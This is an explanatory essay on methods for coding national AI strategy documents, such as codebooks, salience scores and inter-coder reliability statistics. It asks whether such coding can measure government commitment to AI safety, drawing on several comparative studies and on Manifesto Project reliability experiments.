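# Can coding government strategy documents measure national commitment to AI safety?

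## National AI strategies and how researchers turn them into scores

A national AI strategy is an official document that sets out a government's aims and planned actions on artificial intelligence. Canada adopted the first in 2017, and dozens of governments have followed. Researchers sort the sentences of each strategy into categories such as research, jobs or ethics, count how many fall into each, and take the counts as a sign of what the government cares about. This method is called content analysis, and political scientists at the Manifesto Project have used it in much the same way on party election programmes for decades.

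Researchers now use text analysis of national AI strategies to make claims about what governments want. For example, *How countries write their AI futures*, published in LSE Business Review, uses the mapping platform x.Machina and concludes that governments combine their priorities in more varied ways than the familiar American, European and Chinese models suggest. Similar analysis could also be used to rank governments by their commitment to AI safety. Such a ranking would be sound only if different people coding the same strategy gave it roughly the same score, and if the score tracked what the government does.

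### What a strategy is

Which texts are counted depends on how a strategy is defined. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2020) defines one as a set of coordinated government policies meant to maximise the benefits of AI and minimise its costs. The government must have officially adopted the strategy, but need not have funded it. Most governments publish a document, while a few launch a website or set aside some spending and call that the strategy. Our World in Data's *AI Policy (AI Index, 2023)* instead counts any government policy text that sets out to help AI develop and to bring society as much benefit from it as possible, and its definition does not mention harm. A text that fits this definition is primarily a plan for growth, so searching it for safety means using it somewhat differently from how it was intended.

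Usually one ministry leads the drafting and others contribute, though Bradley and colleagues found that many governments do not say which departments took part. Some governments endorse a text that an outside organisation wrote. Companies and other private actors can also take part in drafting. *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, a study of a dozen strategies from 2017 to 2019, traces the interplay between public and private actors back to this stage. A strategy's emphasis may therefore reflect the priorities of an advisory panel as much as those of a cabinet.

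The intended readers differ as well. Bradley and colleagues interviewed human rights defenders and experts on AI governance. Interviewees from civil society organisations valued strategies as lists of promises they could hold a government to, while those from the private sector looked for signs of coming regulation, funding and skills policy. Several interviewees thought the strategies were beginning to shape international norms. A government can therefore address a sentence about safety to campaigners, investors or foreign ministries, and may have a different reason for writing it in each case.

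Counts of national AI strategies differ. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, counts more than 80 countries with a strategy between 2017 and mid-2025, while *Designing national policies for AI* (2025) counts 89 strategies by the end of 2023, only six of them from the least developed countries. Part of the difference may arise because a country can publish more than one strategy. The number is still rising. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Nepal and Jamaica among the newer adopters. Most countries without a strategy are poorer ones. A UN scientific panel found that fewer than a third of developing countries had adopted one, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

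Laws, budgets and election manifestos overlap with strategies in content but differ in what happens when a government ignores them. Laws create duties that courts and regulators can enforce, while strategies usually don't. A budget authorises officials to spend a given sum, whereas a strategy may include spending that parliament has not approved. A manifesto is closer to a strategy because it also lists intentions, but a party writes it to win an election, and voters can punish the party for breaking it. A sitting government can issue a strategy at any point in its term, with no vote depending on it. Some governments use several of these instruments. Japan, South Korea and Italy have all passed national AI laws, which Stanford HAI reports separately from new strategies.

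### From text to score

In *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis, Benoit (2011) divides the work into unitizing, sampling, coding, summarizing and inference. Comparing AI strategies this way takes six steps: choosing the documents, dividing them into units, writing a codebook, assigning codes, adding them up and comparing countries. The following invented passage will go through all six.

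> (1) Artificial intelligence will create jobs in every region. (2) We will train 10,000 specialists, build two computing centres and open public data to start-ups. (3) AI must be fair, respect privacy and be safe for everyone. (4) A new institute will receive 20 million a year to test whether advanced models could help criminals build weapons. (5) We will consider whether companies should have to label AI-generated images.

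The choice of documents can decide the result. The *OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), an online repository covering more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, is an obvious place to start, but some documents can't be found. For Digital Action's *New Report* (2026), a mapping of eight countries in South West Asia and North Africa, researchers found that Morocco had published no relevant policies. They could not locate Tunisia's strategy, although both the government and the media had referred to it. A careless table can make missing data like this look like a score of zero.

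Researchers also have to decide whether one document can represent a whole government. Radu analysed only the national strategies of 25 countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) covers 117 documents, including regulations as well as policies, from the EU, the OECD and most of the 47 countries and territories in the study. The choice matters a good deal for safety. Bradley and colleagues mention that the European Commission published both an AI blueprint and a report on the safety implications of AI, so a researcher who coded only the blueprint would have missed the safety report.

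Researchers then divide the text into coding units, each of which receives one code. The unit can be the whole document. For example, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated each country's strategy high, medium or low on six attributes, including data management. The unit can also be a sentence or a single claim. Benoit gives his students five sentences from a New Zealand party programme that the Manifesto Project's coders should divide into seven units, because one sentence makes three points. The invented passage has five sentences and nine claims, with three claims each in sentences 2 and 3 and one in each of the others.

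Researchers have to define AI safety in the codebook, the written list of categories and rules for applying them. The narrow definition is preventing severe harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. The broad definition adds ethics, bias, privacy, disinformation and consumer protection. Stanford HAI avoids the ambiguity by using "responsible AI" for the wide field and treating safety as one dimension of it, alongside fairness, transparency and privacy. In the invented passage, only sentence 4 concerns safety under the narrow definition, but the broad one also includes sentences 3 and 5, which cover fairness, privacy and labels on artificial images.

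Many codebooks have no safety category whatever. Radu used eight dimensions:

- public-sector adoption
- ethics and responsible AI
- regulatory orientation
- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation
- public investment
- business environment
- workforce skills

Bradley and colleagues used thirteen elements, drawn partly from earlier taxonomies. The list includes ethics and regulation but not safety. It is unclear how a coder would classify sentence 4. Under Radu's scheme, a coder might reasonably choose public investment. One of the earlier taxonomies, from the Canadian research institute CIFAR, counts the creation of new research centres as scientific research. A coder following these rules would put even the world's most serious AI testing programme in the same category as university grants.

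Coders read each unit and apply the rules, but sentence 3 is difficult to code because it contains the word "safe" and nothing in it concerns severe harm. A strict coder would leave it out of the narrow category, and a generous coder would include it. With sentences as units, including it doubles the narrow score, from one sentence in five to two. Careful researchers therefore have at least two people code the same text independently and report how far they agree, using a statistic such as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

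Researchers usually add up the codes by computing salience, the share of the text that a subject takes up. Under the strict reading of sentence 3, the invented passage scores as follows.

| Coding unit | AI safety, narrow sense | AI safety, broad sense |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Claim | 1 of 9 (11%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Whole passage | present | present |

The same five sentences score anywhere from 11% to 60%, depending on which defensible rules a researcher uses. The score also depends on how much the document says about other topics. If the government added five more sentences about computing centres, the narrow score by sentence would fall from 20% to 10%, even though its plans for safety had not changed.

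The last step is to compare countries. Suppose a neighbouring government publishes a strategy that discusses fair and trustworthy AI at length but includes no testing institute. It may well come out ahead on the broad score, but it gets zero on the narrow one. Both rankings could appear under the heading "AI safety", and a reader who saw only one couldn't tell that the other reverses the order.

### Words, money and binding action

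Salience measures attention. Commitment is a stronger idea: a government's readiness to spend money, pass binding rules or make sacrifices for a goal, not just mention it. The word is sometimes used loosely to include mere statements, and the invented passage has plenty of those. Any government can write that AI must be safe for everyone without spending or doing anything. In sentence 4 the government promises 20 million, but this is only a promise until a budget includes the money. Sentence 5 comes closest to binding action, but the government only undertakes to consider it. A coder who counts sentences gives all three statements the same weight.

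Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the Government AI Readiness Index at Oxford Insights, write that a government shows commitment by assigning resources to its vision for AI and by engaging in international cooperation. They find that dedicated AI funding is still lacking in many settings. Where spending figures exist, they often cover AI of every kind, so they can't be read as spending on safety. Stanford HAI, for instance, estimates that the United States put about $20.4 billion into AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Binding action is easier to see, but it can either tighten or loosen regulation. In January 2025 the US president rescinded earlier AI directives by executive order. In August 2025 the European Union began to apply obligations to providers of general-purpose AI models, including risk assessments for models that pose systemic risk.

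A strategy can mention a goal without showing much commitment to it, and human rights are the best-documented example in the early strategies. Bradley and colleagues found that most governments mentioned human rights explicitly, usually in passing, but hardly any explained how they would protect them, even though the same strategies were often quite specific on other subjects. Their interviews also suggested that a government with little desire to protect rights may still include the language to win legitimacy at home and abroad. Human rights and AI safety are different subjects, but a government could include language about safety just as easily.

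Publishers of data on national AI strategies interpret the strategies differently. Our World in Data describes tracking them as a way to gauge how far countries prioritise managing and regulating AI. Stanford HAI is more cautious and says readers should take its map of which countries have a strategy as "policy intent rather than actual progress."

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent codings of the same text agree. Benoit distinguishes stability, where one coder gets the same result on a second reading, from reproducibility, where different coders get the same result, and from accuracy, where coders match a standard that experts set in advance. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Neither guarantees the other. Benoit gives the example of coding every unit of every text as "Economic growth: positive",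 which would be perfectly reliable but worthless.

A less absurd example is a computer that counts the word "safe". In the invented passage, it finds one match every time, in sentence 3, where the government promises nothing specific, and it misses the funded institute in sentence 4. Unreliable coding limits validity, because a score that changes with the coder cannot track anything very closely. But while researchers can establish reliability by repeating the coding, they need evidence from outside the procedure to establish validity.

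Robert Adcock and David Collier describe such evidence in *Measurement Validity*, a 2001 political science article. They distinguish a broad, contested concept from the specific definition a researcher adopts, and then ask whether the indicators and scores fit that definition. They treat validity as one property supported by different kinds of evidence, three of which apply directly to AI strategies.

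Content validation checks whether a codebook covers the concept and excludes anything outside it. A codebook meant to measure attention to safety fails if it has no safety category, or if it counts privacy when the researcher means safety in the narrow sense. Measuring commitment takes more than a list of topics, because coders also have to distinguish funded promises from aspirations.

Convergent validation checks whether a score agrees with other measures of the same thing. For AI safety, the other measure might be ratings from a panel of experts who assess governments without consulting the strategies. Discriminant validation checks that the score does not simply reflect something else, such as the length of the document or the wealth of the country. Agreement between two scores is weak evidence when both come from the same text, because they can share the same mistake.

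Nomological (or construct) validation tests scores against a relationship that researchers already have good reason to believe in. Here the relationship is that governments more committed to a goal do more about it. If the scores do not predict action, either the measure is bad or the assumed relationship is wrong. With commitment defined as readiness to act, the relationship is hard to doubt, although a willing government may still lack the money or the votes. Liu and Turobov found a related mismatch in the AI supply chain, where some governments' policies name different positions from the ones their countries actually hold.

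### What the evidence would look like

If text scores tracked commitment to AI safety, independent coders would rank countries in much the same order, and modest changes to the codebook would not overturn that ranking. Governments with higher scores would later spend more on safety relative to their means, pass more binding rules, and set up AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models or research their risks) with real staff and budgets. When a government rewrote its strategy to say more about safety, its spending or laws would tend to move in the same direction. A narrow safety score should also predict the testing of advanced models better than it predicts privacy law.

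If the scores did not track commitment, high-scoring governments would have no safety budget, and some governments with active institutes would score near zero because they had announced them outside the strategy. Rankings would flip depending on whether AI safety was defined narrowly or broadly. The scores might follow the year of publication more closely than anything a government did, because drafters used whatever vocabulary was current.

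A correlation between scores and action would not by itself show that the scores measure commitment. Rich countries with large AI industries may both write longer passages about safety and fund more research on it, in which case a researcher would learn little from the scores beyond what the size of the economy already showed. A more useful test is whether the scores improve predictions of action made without them.

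## What studies that coded AI strategies found

Researchers have compared national AI strategies across dozens of countries, but few focused on safety. Most wanted to know whether governments copy one another, what role each state sees for itself, or whether the world is dividing into American, European and Chinese camps. When safety appears in their results, it is usually part of a wider category such as ethics or regulation.

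Their methods also differ from the Manifesto Project's. Six of the main comparisons cover between 14 and 74 strategies each, and all six classify each document as a whole rather than calculating the share of its sentences on each subject. They record whether a subject is present, rate the document, or give it a position on a map.

### How the six comparisons work

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, cover the most strategies. They looked for national strategies in 205 countries and found 95. They analyzed the 74 they could obtain and read in English, plus regional strategies from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They read the texts once to build a codebook and again to apply it, recording the passage that justified each code. Then they reduced each code to 1 if it appeared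 anywhere in a strategy and 0 if it did not.

Almost all the strategies support national AI research (71 of 74) and include ethical AI use as a principle (68). Only 23 have human rights among their goals, and fewer than 30 were coded as including legislative and regulatory efforts. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments have converged on the language of ethics but differ on the measures for putting it into practice, and they warn of "ethics washing".

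In LSE Business Review, x.Machina co-founders Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers scored the most recent AI strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They combined the scores into two measures. Governance orientation compares the language about ethics and regulation with the language about growth and innovation. Functional emphasis measures how much a text stresses growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. A clustering procedure then sorted the countries into four groups, which put Germany with Saudi Arabia, and China with India and Japan.

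Growth and innovation count towards both measures, so a new chapter on start-ups would make a strategy look more focused on delivery and less focused on governance. Similarly, the extra sentences about computing centres lowered the invented passage's safety score.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) is the only one of the six studies to rate safety directly. Iluobe and Selvan read the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated each strategy on tone, emphasis on development, safety, and the depth of its framework. They considered classifying the texts by computer but decided they were too few and too varied in genre, length and language. Every strategy scored High on development, while safety ratings ranged from High for Nigeria and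 Morocco to Low for six countries, including Egypt and Senegal.

The other three studies are older. One applied two methods to the same 31 strategies, published between 2017 and 2021. The researchers first coded the strategies by hand and grouped the codes into thirteen functions of the state, such as human capital, ethics, regulation and national security. All 31 strategies covered human capital, and 24 covered ethics. The researchers sorted the functions into three themes, development, control and promotion, and calculated the share of each strategy's functions in each theme. Ireland's strategy had eight functions, four of them under promotion, so it scored 50% for promotion regardless of how much it said about each one.

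They also ran a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each document as a mixture of those groups. They averaged the two results to label each country. The margins could be small. Lithuania scored 37.5% for promotion and 34.5% for control, which put it in the promotion group with the United States and the United Kingdom.

In *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) studied the plans of 54 countries using only a topic model, without giving it a list of subjects to look for. The model grouped the United States, China and Japan around words such as "workforce", "hardware" and "benchmark", and most of Latin America with Spain around words such as "propose", "productive" and "axis". Some of these groupings reflect language more than policy. The team translated non-English texts with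 Google Translate and similar tools, and they note that "axis" is a machine translation of the Spanish *ejes*, meaning objectives. The British spellings "centre" and "programme" are also among the leading words of the German-Swiss and EU topics.

Denford and colleagues used their ratings to cluster 34 countries. *Leveraging national AI strategies for business growth*, a Queensland University of Technology summary for companies, lists the six attributes they rated: data management, algorithmic management, AI governance, capacity development, industry focus and public service orientation.

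| Study | Strategies | What the coders recorded | Closest category to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 | each code present or absent | three sub-codes under ethics, regulation and human-centred AI |
| LSE Business Review | 56 | a score on each of eight themes | ethics or regulation |
| Singh and colleagues | 54 | a mixture of topics found by algorithm | none |
| Denford and colleagues | 34 | High, Medium or Low on six attributes | AI governance |
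| Analysis of state functions | 31 | each function present or absent, plus a topic mixture | ethics or regulation |
| Iluobe and Selvan | 14 | a rating on four dimensions | a safety rating |

It is hard to know how much the hand-coded results depend on who did the coding. Faveri and Bhasin, Iluobe and Selvan, and the researchers who identified the thirteen functions all coded by hand, and none reports a kappa or any other measure of agreement between coders. Readers could use Faveri and Bhasin's spreadsheet to check the passages they coded, but not to find what they overlooked. Singh and colleagues used a topic model, which can give different results on each run, so they built many models and kept the topics that recurred. This makes the word groups more stable, but someone still has to decide what each group means.

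### Whether the studies agree with one another

Comparing two studies that cover the same countries gives a rough test of convergent validity. In the topic-model analysis of 31 strategies, the theme of control took up more than 70% of the strategies of Denmark, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden. The researchers associate this theme with governments that want to protect society from AI's risks. Of these six countries, the x.Machina analysis places only Germany and New Zealand in its cluster of balanced strategies that lean towards ethics and regulation. It groups Denmark and Sweden with the United States in a growth-oriented cluster, and Estonia with China and India in a cluster that gives more weight to economic and public-sector themes. It does not mention the Netherlands.

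South Korea's grouping varies even more. The analysis of 31 strategies places it with China and Japan in a development group, Singh and colleagues group it with Thailand, Ukraine and Mauritius, and the x.Machina analysis puts it with Germany and Canada. However, the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia share a group in both the 31-strategy and x.Machina analyses.

Some of the disagreement may arise because governments revised their strategies between 2021 and 2026. But New Zealand shows that the method alone can make a large difference. The topic model put more than 70% of its strategy under control, while hand coding of the same text favored promotion so strongly that the combined label was promotion. None of these researchers set out to rank countries on safety, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well a safety score would work. It does suggest that how a country's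 AI strategy is classified depends heavily on who classifies it.

### Safety under other headings

Faveri and Bhasin's codebook mentions safety in three sub-codes, each of which combines it with another topic: "Ensure Safety and Security" under human-centred AI, "Safe and Responsible AI" under ethical use, and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks" under regulation. A government could receive all three codes by promising secure data and fair algorithms. In this scheme, the invented passage's vague promise that AI must be "safe for everyone" would score 1, the same as its funded testing institute.

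The age of the texts is part of the reason. Faveri and Bhasin drew their categories from the strategies themselves, and 46 of the 74 date from 2021 or earlier, so their codebook will tend to miss topics that governments started writing about later. They observe that second-generation plans give more weight to safety frameworks, and suggest that future researchers add these to the codebook.

The control theme in the analysis of 31 strategies has a more serious flaw as a measure of concern about risk. It combines ethics and regulation with data, which includes opening up public datasets, and national security, which includes investment in defence AI. A government that promised open data and military AI would therefore score higher on control even if it proposed no safeguards.

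Iluobe and Selvan distinguish proximate safety from structural safety. Proximate safety concerns near-term risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, algorithmic bias and cybercrime. Structural safety covers longer-term dangers, including the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. The published ratings combine the two. Nigeria's strategy, for example, includes a formal risk assessment framework and sorts risks into categories, and it rates High. Yet Iluobe and Selvan found little attention to structural risks in any country's documents. A High rating therefore reflects how prominent ethics, governance and risk management are in a text, and should not be read as a sign of concern about advanced AI.

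### Categories that nearly every strategy meets

Even a well-defined category can't be used to rank countries if they all get the same result. Faveri and Bhasin found ethical AI use in 68 of the 74 strategies they coded, so readers can learn almost nothing about a particular government from its presence. Its absence from the other six might be more informative, although those governments could have covered ethics in a separate document.

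The African ratings also barely vary on framework depth, which comes closer to measuring commitment than anything else in the six codebooks. Framework depth is meant to capture whether a strategy has implementation mechanisms, monitoring systems and enforcement tools, as opposed to aspirational language. Iluobe and Selvan rated 13 of the 14 documents "Substantive" and Mauritania's "Moderate". Nigeria and Benin got the same rating for depth, even though Nigeria's strategy rated High on safety and Benin's Low.

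The strategies may really be similar in depth. Iluobe and Selvan point out that most African countries have no strategy, so their sample consists of the continent's most engaged governments. But they also write that the institutions, monitoring and international commitments needed for longer-term risks are largely absent. A strategy can evidently have a substantive framework for AI in general and very little on AI's most severe risks. Rating the safety provisions alone would probably have separated the countries better.

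A category that fits nearly every document also makes coding look more reliable than it is, as in Benoit's example of coding every unit the same way. Someone who marked all the African documents "Substantive" without reading them would match 13 of the 14 published ratings.

### Which document stands for a country

The x.Machina team used the 2025 AI Action Plan to represent the United States, which placed the country in the growth-oriented cluster. According to LSE Business Review, the legislative recommendations of March 2026, a shorter and more targeted text, would place it elsewhere on the map. Antoine and Chalmers don't regard this as a flaw, because they see strategies as texts that governments write for particular purposes at particular moments. That is reasonable for a study of texts, but it would be a serious problem for a score of national commitment, because the choice of document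 could change a country's score even if its commitment stayed the same.

Singh and colleagues found something similar when they added documents from ministries, departments and commissions to the national plans. The United States shared a topic with China and Japan when only the national plans were analyzed, but each country had its own topic once the other documents were included. The leading words in the American topic included "enforcement", "patent", "disability" and "accuracy". Some of the change comes from the algorithm, which built a new set of topics for the larger collection. But the larger collection also included documents from the agencies that write and enforce rules, and a researcher who read only the national plan would have missed that side of American policy.

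The same may be true of national security. Faveri and Bhasin found it among the goals of only 15 of 74 strategies and suggest that governments may cover it in separate documents, such as Canada's 2026 Defence Industrial Strategy.

Iluobe and Selvan rated both strategies and speeches, so their results show directly how much a rating depends on the source. Nine countries and the African Union appear in both sets, and these are their safety ratings.

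| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Morocco | High | High |
| Ethiopia | Med-High | Low |
| Ghana | Med-High | Medium |
| Rwanda | Med-High | Medium |
| Kenya | Med-High | Medium-High |
| African Union | Med-High | Medium-High |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-High |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |

Half of the ratings are the same for the strategies and the speeches. Four are lower for the speeches, and only South Africa's is higher. Ethiopia is rated above South Africa on the strategies but well below it on the speeches. Iluobe and Selvan open their essay with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". In their discussion, they describe Ethiopia as focusing much more on adoption and South Africa as placing relatively more emphasis on governance, which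 fits the speech ratings better than the strategy ratings.

Neither the speech column nor the strategy column is obviously the right one. Speeches depend on the occasion and the audience, and Iluobe and Selvan included only those in which AI was a central focus. Strategies often have what Iluobe and Selvan call an "abundance bias", meaning aspirational language that may go beyond what a government can carry out in the near term. They therefore present their ratings as a picture of how governments talk about AI in public, not as a direct measure of implementation or capacity. Singh and colleagues similarly call national plans "performative" because governments write them partly as declarations to the rest of the world.

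Governments also borrow language from one another. Faveri and Bhasin found that African strategies follow the African Union's continental strategy more closely than EU members' strategies follow the EU's. They suggest that governments with little capacity to make AI policy may rely on the regional text. If so, some safety passages in African strategies may reflect the priorities of the African Union's drafters. Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda all have the same safety rating as the African Union, though this could easily be a coincidence on a four-step scale.

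Sometimes researchers disagree about whether a strategy exists. Morocco has the highest safety rating in both columns, and Iluobe and Selvan write that it has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI. Yet Digital Action found no relevant policies for Morocco, and Faveri and Bhasin list its strategy as still in progress at the end of 2025. Morocco could therefore be at the top of a ranking, at zero or missing, depending on which team compiled it. Iluobe and Selvan included policy frameworks as well as strategies, so they may have rated a document that the others did not count.

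Codings can also go out of date quickly. The x.Machina analysis, published in May 2026, placed Canada in the cluster of balanced strategies that lean towards ethics and regulation. In June Canada launched a new national strategy, AI for All. According to the OECD, its six pillars include protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy, but also speeding up adoption, building sovereign AI infrastructure and scaling Canadian companies. Coding the new strategy might or might not move Canada to a different cluster.

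### Codings that separate severe risks

Other researchers have used categories close to AI safety in the narrow sense, but they applied them to different documents. Many of them use the AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks. Two of its seven risk domains, "malicious actors and misuse" and "AI system safety, failures and limitations", cover much of the narrow definition.

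*Regulating AI* (2026) applies the seven domains to reports by AI committees in US states. The researchers matched every risk in the reports to the repository's categories and counted each one "regardless of detail or emphasis". The counts could show whether a report mentions dangerous failures of AI systems or only bias, but a passing reference counts as much as a chapter, as it does in Faveri and Bhasin's coding.

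Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, using more than 950 laws, standards and other governance documents from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since used language models to classify about 1,000 documents from the archive. On the page for its *AI Governance Map*, the team cautions that most of the documents are from the US and in English, and that most of those are federal. The patterns therefore mostly reflect what American officials and legislators propose, and can't be used to rank countries.

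*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) describes the most detailed coding of safety. A language model compares two safety documents category by category, scores each comparison from 0 to 5, and records the page numbers and excerpts it relied on. In one example, it distinguishes a document about assessing whether AI could be used for cyberattacks from one about setting up ethics committees and procedures for high-risk AI. A similar comparison of national strategies would show whether a government means tests of dangerous capabilities or a committee on fairness when it refers to safety. But the documents compared in the paper are all about AI safety, whereas many national strategies barely mention it.

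None of the six comparisons of national strategies uses the repository's domains as its codebook. Iluobe and Selvan come closest, because they match their two kinds of safety to domains in the repository. They match proximate safety to three domains (misinformation, discrimination and toxicity, and privacy and security) and structural safety to the socioeconomic and environmental domain. Their mapping leaves out misuse by malicious actors and the failure of AI systems, the two domains closest to the narrow definition.

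## Agreement between human coders: experiments with party manifestos

None of the hand-coded comparisons of AI strategies reports how far its coders agreed. The best evidence on coder agreement comes from party election manifestos, which political scientists have collected and coded on a large scale since 1979. Like a national AI strategy, a manifesto is a long official text that covers many subjects and mixes precise promises with vague ones.

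### The most heavily tested coding scheme

The Manifesto Project has analysed nearly 4,000 manifestos from almost 1,000 parties in more than 50 countries, according to Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*. Volkens, Ares and colleagues (2015), in *Scope, Range, and Extent of Manifesto Project Data Usage*, found 273 articles published in eight leading journals since 2000 that used or discussed the project's work, including some that tested its reliability or criticised it.

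Coders follow a handbook, Volkens (2002), *Manifesto Coding Instructions*. They divide each sentence into "quasi-sentences", each containing one political idea, and assign every quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories, such as "Military: positive", "Social Justice" or "Technology and Infrastructure". Nearly every manifesto is coded only once, by a single coder.

The handbook's practice texts include a sentence from the 1983 manifesto of Britain's Liberal/SDP Alliance. It calls unemployment a scandal that robs people of careers, blights the prospects of the young, wastes national resources, harms industrial recovery, divides the nation and fuels crime. The official solution splits the sentence into seven units and assigns them to six categories: economic goals (twice), labour groups, demographic groups, productivity, social harmony, and law and order. Another reader could reasonably put all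 seven under economic goals.

The handbook has rules for such ties. "We want more social security for workers" could count as welfare or as support for labour, but coders must choose welfare because specific policies take priority over social groups. Farmers are an exception, so anything about agriculture goes under agriculture. Specific policies also take priority over "Political Authority", the category for claims that one's own party is fit to govern and that its rivals are not. Yet when the Alliance attacks Labour's plans for nationalisation and rigid controls over business, the official solution codes the sentence as Political Authority. A coder who applied the rule strictly might have looked for an economic category instead.

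### Kappa and alpha

Suppose two coders read the same 200 sentences of an AI strategy and decide whether each one is about AI safety. Each coder marks 20 sentences, 12 of which the other coder also marks.

| | Coder B: safety | Coder B: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: safety | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Coder A: not safety | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The coders agree on 184 sentences, a raw agreement of 92%. But safety is rare in this text, so they would agree often even if they marked sentences at random. Each marks 10% of the sentences. By chance, both would mark a given sentence 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would leave it unmarked 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time.

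Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case it is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two coders.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from both coders' pooled labels. In the example, the coders disagree on 8% of sentences. Of the 400 pooled labels, 40 are "safety", so two labels drawn at random would differ about 18% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.18, again about 0.56.

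Kappa and alpha are usually close when two coders use simple categories. In an example Benoit gives his students, the coders agree on six of ten articles, but both statistics are only about 0.09. Alpha is more useful when there are several coders or when the codes have an order. For the High, Medium and Low ratings that Iluobe and Selvan gave African strategies, alpha can count a disagreement between High and Low as worse than one between High and Medium, while ordinary kappa counts them equally.

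Rare categories cause most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. For *HebID* (2025), two researchers labelled 304 sentences of Hebrew political text for twelve identities, such as liberal or Zionist. Raw agreement averaged 96%, but kappa averaged 0.77. Raw agreement was higher for the ultra-Orthodox identity (98.7%) than for the liberal one (96.1%), but kappa was lower (0.71 compared with 0.84).

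Researchers conventionally call a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate, between 0.6 and 0.8 substantial, and above 0.8 almost perfect. *Intrinsic group behaviour* (2017), a study of pedestrians walking in pairs, uses these labels but notes that no sound mathematical method exists for judging the absolute value of a kappa. Agreement in the study also depended heavily on the question. The same three coders reached kappas of at least 0.94 on the pedestrians' gender but only 0.64 to 0.73 on how the two people were related.

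### What happened when trained coders repeated the work

In *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) ran the main experiment on the Manifesto Project's scheme. They asked trained coders to code sample manifestos supplied by the project, then compared these codings with one another and with the project's own "gold standard".

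Benoit describes the set-up in his lecture slides. Coders whom the project had trained and used took the test online. They worked on a British text and a New Zealand text, with 17 coders on one and 12 on the other. The texts came from the project's coding instructions and were already split into quasi-sentences, so the coders only had to choose the categories.

Some features of the test made the project's coding look more reliable, and others may have made it look less so. The coders didn't have to split the text themselves, a step that also causes disagreement. Some of them may also have seen the official answers, because the handbook prints sample texts from both countries with the codes alongside. On the other hand, people may take less care over an online test than over paid coding. The gold standard is also just one expert's reading, so a coder who departs from it isn't always wrong.

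Mikhaylov and colleagues then built a misclassification matrix for each category, a table that records how often coders correctly classified units belonging to that category and how often they put them in each of the others. A researcher who found a kappa of 0.5 for a safety category would know that coders often disagreed, but would need the matrix to see whether they had put safety sentences under ethics, research funding or national security.

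They concluded that misclassification was a "serious and systemic problem" and that the project should significantly simplify its scheme. *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, which all three researchers later wrote with others, identified the scheme's complexity and the uncertain boundaries between categories as major sources of the problem.

The errors also affected the project's best-known product, its left-right score. The score is the percentage of a manifesto's units in right-wing categories minus the percentage in left-wing ones, so it can run from −100 to 100. In one set of results on Benoit's slides, a text scores 25.2 in the official coding and 5.96 from the median test coder, a gap of about 19 points. The British and New Zealand samples are less than 39 points apart in the official coding, so the median coder was off by about half the distance between them.

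Scores should drop towards zero when coders scatter units among the wrong categories. A right-wing text's score shrinks because coders put some of its units in left-wing categories and others in categories that count for neither side. In a measure of AI safety, the same kind of error would make a government with an unusually strong safety strategy look average.

### Where one unit ends and the next begins

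Coders ordinarily also have to split the text into units, and the Benoit slides include results from the project's own tests of this step. Coders who split the same document mostly produced between 120 and 220 units, with a standard deviation of 19. A coder who splits the text more finely increases the denominator of every salience score in the document.

*Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts* (Däubler, Benoit and colleagues, 2012) examined whether splitting sentences into quasi-sentences is worth the extra work. It treats a natural sentence as ending at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon, and counts each bullet point as a sentence. A computer can apply this rule almost without error. The Alliance's sentence on unemployment contains two semicolons, so it would make three units by this rule and seven by the project's. The Euromanifestos Project,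 which codes party programmes for European Parliament elections, counted 112 quasi-sentences in a 1999 training text from the British Liberal Democrats that has 83 natural sentences.

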